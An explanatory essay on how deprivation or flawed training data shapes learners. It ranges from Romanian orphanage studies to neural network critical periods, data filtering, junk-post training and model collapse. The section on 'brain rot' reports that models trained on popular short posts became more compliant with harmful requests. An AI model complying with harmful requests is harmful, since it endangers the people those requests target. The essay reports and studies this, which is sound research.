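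Foster care helped the children but did not make them typical. Charles Nelson and his colleagues on the project reported in 2007 that the average IQ at four and a half was about 81 in the foster care group, 73 in the group that received usual care, and 109 among children raised by their families. On these figures, foster care closed less than a quarter of the gap between the usual care group and the family-raised children. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* also describes the recovery as incomplete, and *Early stress exposure* notes a suggestion that leaving the institution early was especially important.

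Because a draw decided who went to foster care, any systematic difference between the two institutional groups must come from the assignment. Comparing these groups with the family-raised children cannot establish the effect of the institutions themselves, because the family-raised children may have differed in other ways. The trial probably underestimates how much foster care can do, because the researchers did not prevent anyone from leaving an institution and many children in the usual-care group later moved to families. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* reports that by about age 12, the children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives in institutions.

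That study's title also gives a possible reason why recovery is hard. If early deprivation disrupts associative learning, the ability to connect one event with another, it damages part of what a child needs to catch up. However, *Normalization of EEG activity among previously institutionalized children placed into foster care*, a 12-year follow-up, reported that the electrical activity of the foster children's brains became more typical.

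Neglect can lower children's IQ and also produce an unusual pattern of autistic features. The English and Romanian Adoptees study followed 165 Romanian children who had spent between 1 and 43 months in institutions, along with 52 children adopted within the UK who had never lived in one. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi-autism arising following extreme institutional deprivation* (Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy et al., 2023) reports that 28 of the Romanian children showed marked autistic features, a pattern the psychiatrist Michael Rutter called *quasi-autism*. Compared with other autistic children, they approached people unusually often, had more intense and narrow interests, and were less likely to be boys.

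Many adoptees also had *disinhibited social engagement*. Their parents described them as too friendly, intrusive and unaware of social boundaries. These children readily approached people, but in unusual ways, whereas a child who had only lacked practice with people might be awkward or slow to speak. Calling their social skills low would therefore miss much of the problem.

Rodriguez-Perez and colleagues compared three groups. They left out two of the 28 children because of other biological risks, such as fetal alcohol syndrome.

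| Measure | At most six months in an institution, or none (116 people) | Over six months, no quasi-autism (75) | Over six months, quasi-autism (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated IQ at age 6 | 101 | 88 | 80 |
| Young adults not in work, education or training | 11% | 26% | 59% |
| Young adults registered disabled | 1% | 6% | 44% |
| Had ever had a romantic relationship | 88% | 86% | 57% |
| Life satisfaction (out of 25) | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.8 |

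The autistic features, including much of the unusual social behaviour, persisted into adulthood despite rapid early progress and more than 20 years in mostly well-functioning adoptive homes. Repetitive behaviour decreased, but problems with communication grew somewhat worse. By contrast, IQ rose faster in both groups that had spent over six months in institutions than in the third group, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

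Romanian children who left the institutions within six months had no more of these problems than the British adoptees. The risk was much higher among those who stayed longer, but it increased little with each extra month after that. Nearly all of the children had entered soon after birth, so those who stayed longer were also older when they left. This makes it hard to separate the effect of longer deprivation from the effect of leaving at an older age.

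*Severe psychosocial deprivation in early childhood is associated with increased DNA methylation* reports that the children entered the institutions at an average age of about ten days, when few disabilities of this kind are visible. This is a reason to doubt that parents sent away children who already seemed disabled. It is harder to say what in the institutions did the damage, because the children lacked food, conversation and affection at the same time.

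Quasi-autism is the best evidence here that a bad environment can make a person different as well as less capable, but this evidence has limits. Most of the children who spent over six months in an institution did not develop quasi-autism, though they had stayed about as long as those who did. The environment must have acted together with something else, perhaps the children's genes or differences in their care. Later work found that the adoptees' autistic features resembled those of other autistic people more than Rutter had first thought, so the deprivation did not produce a pattern unknown elsewhere. The adults with quasi-autism were about as satisfied with their lives, and as close to their parents, as the other adoptees.

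A good home with more specific help may work better than a good home alone. Rodriguez-Perez, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Childhood post-adoption experiences and the long-term trajectories of deprivation-specific neurodevelopmental problems*, found that the Romanian adoptees who had received psychological therapy or special educational support by age 11 improved more between 11 and their early twenties than those who had not. Therapy was associated with improvements in attention and disinhibited behaviour, and educational support with improvements in autistic symptoms and IQ.

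Therapy was not assigned at random. Children with more autistic symptoms at 11 were more likely to have had it (40% versus 14%), and they also had more room to improve. But therapy was linked to improvement even among the children with many symptoms, so this probably doesn't fully explain the link. Testing whether children recover when given only a loving family could therefore have made some of these problems look more permanent than they were.

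### Genie and the feral children

In 1970, social workers in California discovered a 13-year-old girl, known as Genie, whose father had kept her shut in a room for most of her life and beaten her for making noise. Over the next few years she learned many words but not normal grammar. Textbooks often cite her case as evidence of a critical period for language.

Genie's case cannot establish whether growing up without language gave her an incomplete intelligence or a different kind. Her father believed she was mentally disabled from early childhood, and nobody could later find out whether he was right. She had been hungry, beaten and isolated as well as deprived of language. Researchers also disagree about how much grammar she learned, and her care after her rescue was unstable.

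The older stories are even weaker evidence. Around 1800, villagers in southern France caught Victor of Aveyron, a boy of about 12. He learned a little written language but hardly spoke. The physician Philippe Pinel thought Victor had been disabled from birth, which might be why his family abandoned him. Two Indian girls, Kamala and Amala, supposedly grew up among wolves, but the story depends mainly on the missionary who ran their orphanage, and later investigators doubted it.

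Byrnes's commenter, who had never heard of a brilliant feral child, was therefore relying on a handful of children who might have struggled in any home. Late learners of sign language are better evidence because there are many more of them, most grew up in caring families, and researchers could compare them with people who differed mainly in when they were first exposed to a language.

### How far this applies to machines

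Brains have drives that neural networks lack. Nobody rewarded the Nicaraguan children for inventing grammar, but they wanted to talk to one another. A network trained to predict fragments of a language scores well by reproducing them, and its training doesn't push it to turn them into a richer language. So a child might make up for poor data where a network would not.

In other cases the network has the advantage. Critical periods in animals follow a biological timetable, but an engineer can keep a network's learning rate high indefinitely or restore a copy saved before the damage. Hunger and fear also harm a child's body, and bad training text does nothing similar to a network. Artificial networks can have critical periods too, but we can't use experiments on kittens to predict when.

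The kittens and the late learners of sign language show that a sound learner does not always fill its gaps once it gets adequate data. A particular network may still do so if its early training does not reduce its ability to learn later.

People born blind offer a more direct comparison, because a language model trained only on text also learns about appearance without seeing. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind people, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of the 2023 model GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 objects was likely to have. In each of the 30 pairs of objects, one had a reason to be colourful, such as a fairy tale book, whose colours attract children, and the other was plainer, such as an instruction manual.

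Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to objects that had a reason to be colourful. Individual blind people's estimates matched the sighted average at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for sighted people. GPT-4's estimates matched those of either group at about 0.5. When the researchers looked only at the difference within each pair, GPT-4's answers matched blind people's fairly well (0.60), but their match with sighted people's (0.23) could have been chance. Learning about colour from language alone may affect people and machines in similar ways.

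Their explanations were less alike. A blind participant reasoned that bright colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the fairy tale book, but based its answer about manuals on "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether the model had a theory of why objects are colourful or drew on the vast amount of text it was trained on. GPT-4 and a blind person also differ in how they learn, not only in the data they learn from. With artificial networks, researchers can separate these two factors by training the same network once on normal data and once on spoiled data.

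## Neural networks trained on missing, noisy, degraded or misleading data

A network that begins its training on blurred images may never classify sharp images as well as a normally trained one, no matter how many sharp images it trains on later. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) reported this effect and compared it to the critical periods of kittens and children. In later experiments, researchers have tested how permanent the damage is and whether other flaws in the training data cause similar damage.

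### Blurred images at the start

Achille and colleagues trained neural networks on a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail but kept the broad shapes and colours. After a certain number of *epochs* (passes through all the training images), they switched to sharp images and trained for another 160 epochs. A comparison network trained only on sharp images, for 160 epochs.

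If the blur lasted longer than about 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up making many more errors than the comparison network, up to three times as many. It had received all the same normal training, so the extra errors must have come from what it learned first.

The harm also depended on when the blur began. When Achille and colleagues blurred the images for only 40 epochs and varied the starting point, the harm was greatest if the blur began at around epoch 30, when a normal network's accuracy is still rising quickly. Blur that began much later did little or no harm.

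Replacing every image with random noise did less lasting harm to the network than blurring the images. A network can learn nothing about cats or ships from noise, so it can only memorise which label goes with which pattern. Blurred images contain some information, and the network learns to classify them without using fine detail. Achille and colleagues saw this in the network's first layer, where each unit responds to a small visual pattern. Many of these patterns are finely detailed in a normal network, but after a long period of blur they were all smooth, and they stayed smooth after training switched to sharp images.

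Turning the images upside down or consistently swapping the labels, for example by calling every cat a ship, did almost no lasting harm. An upside-down cat still has edges and fur, so the early layers can learn much the same things from it as from an upright one. Swapped labels are false, but they did less damage than the blur, and the network recovered from them quickly because only its last layer had to change.

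To explain the timing, Achille and colleagues estimated how strongly the network's output depends on its weights. If a small change to a weight barely affects the output, the network is hardly using that connection. They added up this dependence over all the weights, a quantity called the trace of the Fisher information matrix:

$$\operatorname{tr}(F)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w(y\mid x)}\Big[\big\lVert\nabla_w\log p_w(y\mid x)\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

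Here $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ gives to label $y$ for image $x$. The total rises steeply early in training and falls once accuracy levels off, and the network's sensitivity to blur follows nearly the same curve. Networks normally rely mostly on their middle layers, but one trained on blurred images for a long time at the start relied mostly on its top layers, and its middle layers remained underdeveloped after the blur ended. If the blur ended sooner, the network could still come to rely more on its middle layers again.

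Achille and colleagues found critical periods in several kinds of network and with two training methods, and the damage was greater in deeper networks. But early blur can also help. Vogelsang and colleagues (2018) trained networks to recognise faces, and those that saw blurred faces first and sharp ones later coped with a wider range of blur than those that started with sharp faces. Human babies' vision also starts out blurry. So whether a poor start is a flaw depends partly on what the network must do later.

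### Two channels that did not develop together

In *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*, Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) gave a network something like two eyes by cutting each image in half and sending the halves through separate pathways that joined at a later layer. They first trained the network with only the right half blurred, then on normal images for 180 epochs.

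They wanted to know whether each unit near the output used both halves. To find out, they held one half of the image fixed, varied the other, and measured how much the unit's activity changed. If $V_L$ is the variance when the left half changes and $V_R$ the variance when the right half changes, the unit's score is

$$\frac{V_L-V_R}{V_L+V_R}$$

A unit scores 0 if it depends equally on both halves of the image and 1 if it depends only on the left half. In a normal network, the scores clustered around 0. When the early blur lasted long enough, they clustered around 1, even though both halves were sharp for the last 180 epochs. Accuracy fell too, but it reflected little of this change because the network could classify most images from the left half alone.

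Mismatched halves had a similar effect. When the two halves came from different images early in training, most units came to depend on only one side, even though neither side was ever blurred. Accuracy fell more in a task that required combining the two sources. Kleinman and colleagues trained a network to recognise 400 human actions from pairs of video frames, which reveal motion only when compared. Early training on mismatched frames lowered the final accuracy by up to 20%.

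Changing the objective greatly reduced this damage. Kleinman and colleagues first trained the same kind of network to fill in hidden patches of the frames, which it could do better by using one frame to reconstruct the other. They trained it to name the action only afterwards. Mismatched frames early in training did much less lasting harm to this network.

Kleinman and colleagues used a simplified network, whose units only add and multiply, to explain why depth matters. With one layer of weights and uncorrelated inputs, each input's weight learns independently of the rest. With two layers, the inputs share weights, so switching one input off can delay learning about another. The network learns a set of patterns that link inputs to outputs, and the strength $a$ of each pattern grows over time $t$ according to

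$$a(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/a_0}$$

where $s$ is the pattern's final strength, $a_0$ its initial strength, and $\tau$ sets the time scale. If $a_0$ is 0.01, a pattern with a final strength of 3 is half learned at about $0.95\tau$, and one with a final strength of 1 at about $2.3\tau$. The network learns strong patterns first, and removing an input changes what the patterns are and when it learns them. The simplified network in this example eventually recovered, but ordinary networks did not. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) also concludes that critical periods depend mainly on depth and on the structure of the data.

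### Is the damage permanent?

In the main experiment by Achille and colleagues, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch. After 100 epochs of blurred images, it was below a twentieth of its starting value, so each training step on the sharp images could change the network only slightly. Pawlak (2025) repeated the experiment in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks* and found the same lasting loss. But when Pawlak also reset the learning rate to its original value at the end of the blur, the loss almost disappeared.

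Pawlak found the same when the early flaw was too little data rather than blur. A network first trained on only 1,000 of the 50,000 images, all sharp, ended up performing even worse than one first trained on blurred images. Resetting the learning rate completely removed this deficit.

Achille and colleagues had already found a critical period with a constant learning rate, and concluded that a falling rate could not be the whole cause. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. Their finding and Pawlak's are compatible if a low rate prevents the network from recovering, whether the rate starts low or falls during training. Pawlak also found that the higher the new rate, the better the network recovered.

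It is harder to say whether the reset repaired the network or replaced it. A higher learning rate overwrites more of what a network has learned, and an extremely high one resembles starting again from random weights. Pawlak did not measure how much of the original network survived. The result does show that the network could still learn fine detail, unlike Hubel and Wiesel's kittens, for which no comparable reset was available.

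The repair worked less well when Pawlak corrupted only some of the categories. These networks could still have high overall accuracy, but often mistook images from the normal categories for images from the corrupted ones. Pawlak's paper is a short preprint based on one collection of small images, so larger networks may respond differently.

Language models do not seem to have a critical period for learning a second language. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that late exposure to the second language did not hurt the models' performance. The researchers had to make the models' weights harder to change partway through training to produce a critical period.

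### A missing subject

Leaving a subject out of the training data gives a network less to learn, without misleading it as blur does. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about potentially dangerous areas of biology from the pretraining data of language models with 6.9 billion weights. Their strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents. They compared the filtered models with one of the same architecture trained on the same amount of unfiltered text.

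Filtering the training data left the models with much less knowledge of the dangerous subject. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated abilities when they tested the models with questions on dozens of other subjects, everyday physical situations and reading comprehension.

O'Brien and colleagues tried two ways of supplying the filtered models with the missing knowledge. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the models could usually find and use it, so they could still understand facts they hadn't learned. Further training worked less well, and the models remained resistant to it after 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

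Strictly speaking, the filtered models failed the second repair test, but this is weak evidence that they are different systems. The extra text was only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in their original training, and it probably replaced only a small part of what the filter had removed.

A model can also appear to lack knowledge that it still has. O'Brien and colleagues took models that had learned the subject and trained them to suppress it. At first these models did about as badly on the subject as the filtered ones, and only further training revealed the difference. After that training, even on unrelated text, much of the suppressed knowledge returned, while the filtered models still lacked it.

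In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues added documents containing false information about the subject, hoping to make the filtered models even harder to retrain. This helped little, and the models' scores on the subject often rose. They suspect that errors invented separately for each document did not form a coherent false belief, and that the documents may still have helped the models guess answers. This fits the results on noisy rewards, where errors without a pattern had less effect on what a model learned.

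### Models trained only on old text

Other researchers have left whole periods of history out of the training data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, using the same architecture and amount of computation.

Talkie, the model trained on old publications, scored lower on average than its twin. Many of the questions were about things that did not exist in 1930, and removing those questions roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that the remaining gap comes from the mix of subjects in the old publications and from errors in scanning them.

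Scanning software can introduce severe errors. In one passage from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, it turned "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4" and scattered stray symbols among the words. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. The errors slowed learning, as the theory of random noise predicts, but nobody has shown that this was their only effect.

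Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found another reason why historical models score low. They trained their model, TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and several other models on a standard task in which the model chooses the most plausible of four continuations of an everyday scene. They kept only questions about timeless activities, such as cooking and fishing, then had another AI model rewrite some of them in 1800s prose.

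| Model | Latest training text | Score with modern wording | Score with old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. The old wording lowered the modern models' scores and raised the historical models' scores, although talkie's gain was small enough to be due to chance. Some of what looked like weak reasoning was therefore unfamiliarity with modern prose. Wording doesn't explain the whole gap, because Qwen3-4B still had the highest score in both columns. Luo and colleagues also had far less text to train on than the developers of modern models.

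Information about later events leaked into both historical models, despite their makers' intentions. An earlier version of talkie correctly named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. TypewriterLM had learned about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently because the library catalogue dated some long-running series by their first volume. Such leaks matter most when researchers want to test what a model can infer on its own.

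Levine and colleagues tried one experiment of this kind by asking historical models to write programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. They put a few example programs in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem. The historical models solved far fewer problems than modern models, and their correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of inverse operations, and larger historical models were slightly better at such problems. However, a few examples in a prompt supply very little of what the training data lacked. A fuller test would continue talkie's training on modern text and then compare it with its twin.

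Other groups have built similar models. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth built the Ranke-4B models, which have cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946. Their *History LLMs* describes how historians and machine learning researchers have begun to work together on such models. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the idea to Classical Chinese.

These models may differ from modern ones in character as well as knowledge. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive text. They also ask how much of what researchers believe about language models is really about the web, which directly or indirectly supplied the training text of nearly all modern models. Leaving out the last century's text removes facts and gives more weight to the people who wrote earlier. If the data argument is right, this would change the characters a model can simulate.

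### Junk posts and skipped reasoning

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a trained model continues its training on trivial posts from Twitter (now X). They defined junk in two ways. The first was short, popular posts, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and reposts in total. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no such reactions. The second was superficial or sensational posts, identified by another AI model that agreed with human judges 76% of the time.

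In one study, researchers trained four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, on junk posts or on the same amount of control text. They then briefly trained all the models to follow instructions, using the same method for each. On average, the junk made the models worse at reasoning and at finding information in long texts. It also made them more likely to comply with harmful requests.

Xing and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on junk and control posts mixed in different proportions. The table shows the model's accuracy on difficult school science questions when it was asked to reason step by step. Its accuracy was 77.2% before it was trained on any of the posts.

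| Share of junk | Junk means short and popular | Junk means superficial or sensational |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| 20% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 69.3% | 77.3% |
| 80% | 64.1% | 77.6% |
| 100% | 57.2% | 67.7% |

When the junk posts were short and popular, accuracy fell as their share of the mixture rose. When they were superficial, accuracy fell only if the mixture contained nothing else, and including even 20% of better posts prevented the loss. Junk chosen by popularity alone lowered accuracy by 16.6 points compared with the control posts, and junk chosen by length alone lowered it by 10 points. Xing and colleagues do not know exactly what popular posts have in common that would cause this.

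Most of the additional mistakes came from skipped reasoning. The model answered without working through the question, or made a plan and left out some of the steps. In 84% of the junk-trained model's failures, it had not reasoned at all before answering. It may just have picked up a habit of brevity from short posts. To test that explanation, Xing and colleagues showed the model a critique of its failures and asked it to try again. When the model wrote the critique itself, it skipped fewer steps but made more errors. Critiques from a stronger model helped, but they also supplied reasoning that the damaged model might have been unable to produce. So brevity does not seem to be the whole problem.

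The researchers then tried to repair the model by training it on up to 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. Further training on ordinary web text helped less. Before these repairs, the model's accuracy on the science questions was 20 points below the original's, and the best repair left it 17.3 points below. It recovered more on long texts, where the gap shrank from about 23 points to 9.

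The repair failed, but that is not strong evidence of permanent damage. The largest amount of clean web text tried was 2.4 million tokens, which is tiny compared with a model's original training data. The instruction examples were also general and may have done little to teach step-by-step reasoning. Some of the remaining gap did not come from junk, because training on the long, unpopular control posts had also lowered accuracy, from 77.2% to 72.1%. Xing and colleagues call their work a pilot study and do not claim that posts from other platforms would have the same effect.

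The same caution applies to the model's apparent personality. On a questionnaire about how to act in various situations, its psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 out of 100 after training on short, popular posts. But training on the control posts also raised it, to 39.7, and other traits changed inconsistently.

### Training on the output of other models

Models can also degrade the training data of later models. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that if each generation of a model trains on text from the previous one, quality falls and rare content disappears. They called this *model collapse*. Suppose a word makes up one in a thousand words of human text, and a model writes 1,000 words by copying these frequencies. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, a model trained only on those 1,000 words will never use it, and neither will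 any later model in the chain.

This happens when each generation's output replaces the human text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) asked what would happen if the human text and all earlier output stayed in the training set. They worked out the answer for a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship. If the first generation's error is $c$, then the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=nc,\qquad E_{\text{keep}}\le c\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right)$$

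After ten generations, replacing the data gives an error of $10c$, while keeping it gives at most about $1.55c$. If the data is kept, the error never exceeds about $1.65c$, however many generations follow. In experiments with language and image models, keeping the real data also avoided collapse.

Later studies disagree about how serious model collapse is. Dohmatob and colleagues showed in *Strong Model Collapse* that in some simple models, even 1% synthetic data can stop performance from improving as the training set grows. But Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argued that many of the worst predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions. They also counted eight definitions of model collapse, which differ in severity, since an error that stops shrinking is much less serious than one that grows without limit. Developers also usually select or check synthetic text before training on it, whereas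 the early experiments used whatever the previous model produced.

### Texture, background and other shortcuts

Data can mislead a network even when every image is sharp and every label is correct. In photographs of elephants, wrinkled grey skin nearly always appears with an elephant's shape, so a network can do well by recognising either one. Brendel and Bethge (2019) trained a network to classify images from small details alone. It combined evidence from patches of 33 by 33 pixels, without using their arrangement, and its top five guesses included the right label 87.6% of the time.

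Geirhos and colleagues (2018) made images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. They showed these images to people and to networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's matched the shape 96% of the time, compared with only 22% for ResNet-50, a standard network.

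The researchers then made a new version of ImageNet by repainting every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. An elephant might now have the brushstrokes of a seascape, so texture no longer predicted the label. When ResNet-50 trained on these images, it chose the shape 81% of the time. The architecture was the same, so the original training data must have contributed to the earlier network's preference for texture. The result shows that ResNet-50 could acquire a more human preference, but because Geirhos and colleagues trained this network from scratch, it doesn't show how easily an established preference could be changed.

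Ordinary choices in preparing the photographs also affect whether networks rely on shape. Developers often train networks on small random crops of each image, which can cut off an object's outline. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) found that larger crops, combined with random colour changes, noise and blur, made networks classify most of the conflicting images by shape.

Newer models have moved closer to people on this test. In 2023, a Google network with 22 billion weights, trained on far more photographs, chose the shape 87% of the time. Gavrikov and colleagues (2024) tested models that answer questions about images in words and could move one model's preference for shape from 49% to 72% by changing the prompt. None of the models they tested reached the human figure.

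Burgert and colleagues (2025) criticised the test itself because it forces a choice between two cues, and so does not measure how much a network needs either one. They removed shape, texture or colour from images and measured how much performance fell. By this measure, the older networks relied mainly on local shape, such as short stretches of outline, and not on texture. People coped better than the networks when local shape was missing, so a difference remained, though not quite the one Geirhos and colleagues had described.

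A shortcut may affect only a small part of a network. In the training images of one widely used set of bird pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water and 95% of land birds in front of land. Networks trained on these images often misclassify a waterbird in a forest. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) retrained only the last layer of such a network, using a small set of pictures in which the background gave no clue to the type of bird. Accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background rose from about 75% to about 93%.

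The researchers did not change the earlier layers, so those layers must already have encoded the birds themselves. The network had learned what it needed but gave too much weight to the background. Early blur is harder to repair because it leaves the earlier layers without the fine-detail detectors that the later layers need.

The table compares the flaws by what they did to the network and how far researchers could reverse or prevent it.

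| Flaw | Effect | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Early blur | Lasting loss of accuracy and few detectors for fine detail | Little at a low learning rate, almost fully after a reset |
| Early random noise | Smaller lasting loss | Partly, with normal training |
| Upside-down images or swapped labels | Wrong answers while the flaw lasts | Yes, quickly |
| One channel blurred, or two channels mismatched | Units that use only one channel, often with a smaller loss of accuracy | Not by normal training, but a different objective largely prevented it |
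| A subject filtered out | Ignorance of that subject, with no observed loss elsewhere | Yes when the prompt supplies the facts, but slowly through retraining |
| Only old text | No modern facts, older style and values, lower general scores | Not fully tested |
| Scanning errors | Slower learning | Partly prevented by simple cleaning of the text |
| Junk posts | Skipped reasoning and poorer use of long texts | Partly, in small-scale attempts |
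| Model output in place of human text | Loss of rare content and growing errors | Largely prevented by keeping the human text |
| Texture that predicts the label | Less use of overall shape than in people | Largely prevented by training on restyled images |
| Background that predicts the label | Errors when the background is unusual | Largely, by retraining the last layer |

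## Whether systems that behave alike also work alike inside

In the experiment with bird pictures, a network that often misclassified waterbirds had still learned to encode them, so a network's mistakes can be a poor guide to how it works inside. Its correct answers may be no better a guide. Two pupils can both recite the multiplication table up to 12 × 12, although one has memorised 144 answers and the other works each one out. A teacher can tell them apart by asking a question outside the table, such as 13 × 14.

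Researchers disagree about how much capable networks can differ inside. Some think doing well at enough tasks forces every network towards the same internal solution. If so, flawed training can only leave a network short of that solution, and better training will bring it closer. Others think many internal solutions can perform equally well, so training could lead a network to an unusual one without lowering its scores. Richens and Everitt's theorem is compatible with both views, because it guarantees that a robust agent has learned the relevant causes but not that it encodes them in any particular way.

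### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known case for a single solution in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks with different architectures, objectives and data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. A photograph of a beach and a sentence about it are like two shadows of one scene, and a network that learns enough from either should end up modelling the scene itself.

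One reason to expect systems that behave alike to work alike inside is that modern networks have to do many things. A network that only has to identify which of two cities is further north could encode latitude and ignore longitude. If it also has to calculate the distance between them, it needs both. Each new task narrows the range of representations that would work.

Greater capacity should also help, because if one representation is best, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it. In the earlier curve-fitting example, only the learner that could represent the true curve found the same answer from either range of data.

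A large network could still fit its data in many needlessly complicated ways. Huh and colleagues argue that deep networks are biased toward simple solutions and that this bias gets stronger as they grow, which would lead different networks to the same simple solution.

These arguments don't establish that systems that behave alike also work alike inside. Tasks limit what information a network must encode, but not how it encodes it. For example, a network could store each city's distances from Paris, Tokyo and Lima instead of its latitude and longitude, and still answer the same questions. A given set of tasks may also have no single best representation. Which solutions count as simple depends on the architecture, so networks with similar architectures might develop similar representations because they share a bias.

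Huh and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn which things tend to occur together. For two things $a$ and $b$, the similarity of their representations approaches, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Suppose beaches and boats each appear in 10% of scenes. If they were unrelated, they would appear together in 1% of scenes. If they appear together in 5%, the ratio is 5 and $K$ is about 1.6. A network trained on photographs and one trained on captions would both arrive at 1.6, provided the captions mention every beach and every boat.

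The proof depends on the condition that each observation preserves everything about the event behind it, but real captions leave out most of a scene. Colour comes fairly close to the ideal case. Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colours are from which ones occur near each other in photographs, and the result resembled both an arrangement learned from text and human colour perception. But a belief in free speech is hard to express in a picture, and words cannot fully convey a solar eclipse. Flawed data also break this condition if they leave out or misreport part of the world, so the hypothesis does not predict that networks will converge regardless of how they are trained.

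### Counting shared neighbours

Researchers cannot compare two networks value by value, because the seventh unit in one has no particular relation to the seventh unit in the other. They can compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues find the $k$ items whose representations lie closest to each item in each network, then calculate the average share of neighbours that the networks have in common:

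$$m=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)|}{k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of items, and $S_f(i)$ and $S_g(i)$ are the neighbours of item $i$ in networks $f$ and $g$. The table shows an invented example with five captioned photographs and $k=2$. One network takes the photographs as input and the other takes the captions.

| Item | Two nearest in the image network | Two nearest in the language model | Shared |
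|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog, wolf | Dog, wolf | 2 |
| Dog | Wolf, cat | Cat, sledge | 1 |
| Wolf | Dog, cat | Dog, cat | 2 |
| Sledge | Bus, wolf | Dog, wolf | 1 |
| Bus | Sledge, dog | Sledge, cat | 1 |

The networks share 7 of 10 neighbours, so the score is 0.7. This is only 0.2 above chance, because each item has only four possible neighbours and two unrelated networks would score 0.5 on average.

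Huh and colleagues applied this measure to 78 image networks and found that networks that could do more tasks were more alike. They then compared image networks with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using ten neighbours for each. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the image networks. In a separate test, more detailed captions also increased the match.

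The highest scores for images and text were only about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01, so the networks have something in common, but most of their neighbours differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also note that people often design AI systems to resemble human minds, which could make the systems converge even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

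"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" adapts Tolstoy to sum up its results for image networks: "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." If this is right, an incomplete network is not simply a smaller copy of a complete one. Poorly trained networks can differ greatly from one another, but better training should make them more alike.

Another test is to join parts of two networks. Lenc and Vedaldi reported in 2015 that the early layers of a network trained on photographs of objects could feed the later layers of one trained on photographs of places through a simple connecting layer, and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones, perhaps because nearly all image networks begin by detecting edges.

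### Correcting for the size of the networks

Large networks can score higher on similarity for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two such reasons.

Some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities, including those between unrelated items such as a cat and a bus. A common one is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. Two networks that assign random values to every item should score about 0, but the score rises with their *width*, the number of values they use for each item, because some patterns match by accident when there are many values and few items. In the comparisons of images and captions, the width ranged from about 0.2 to 8 times the number of items.

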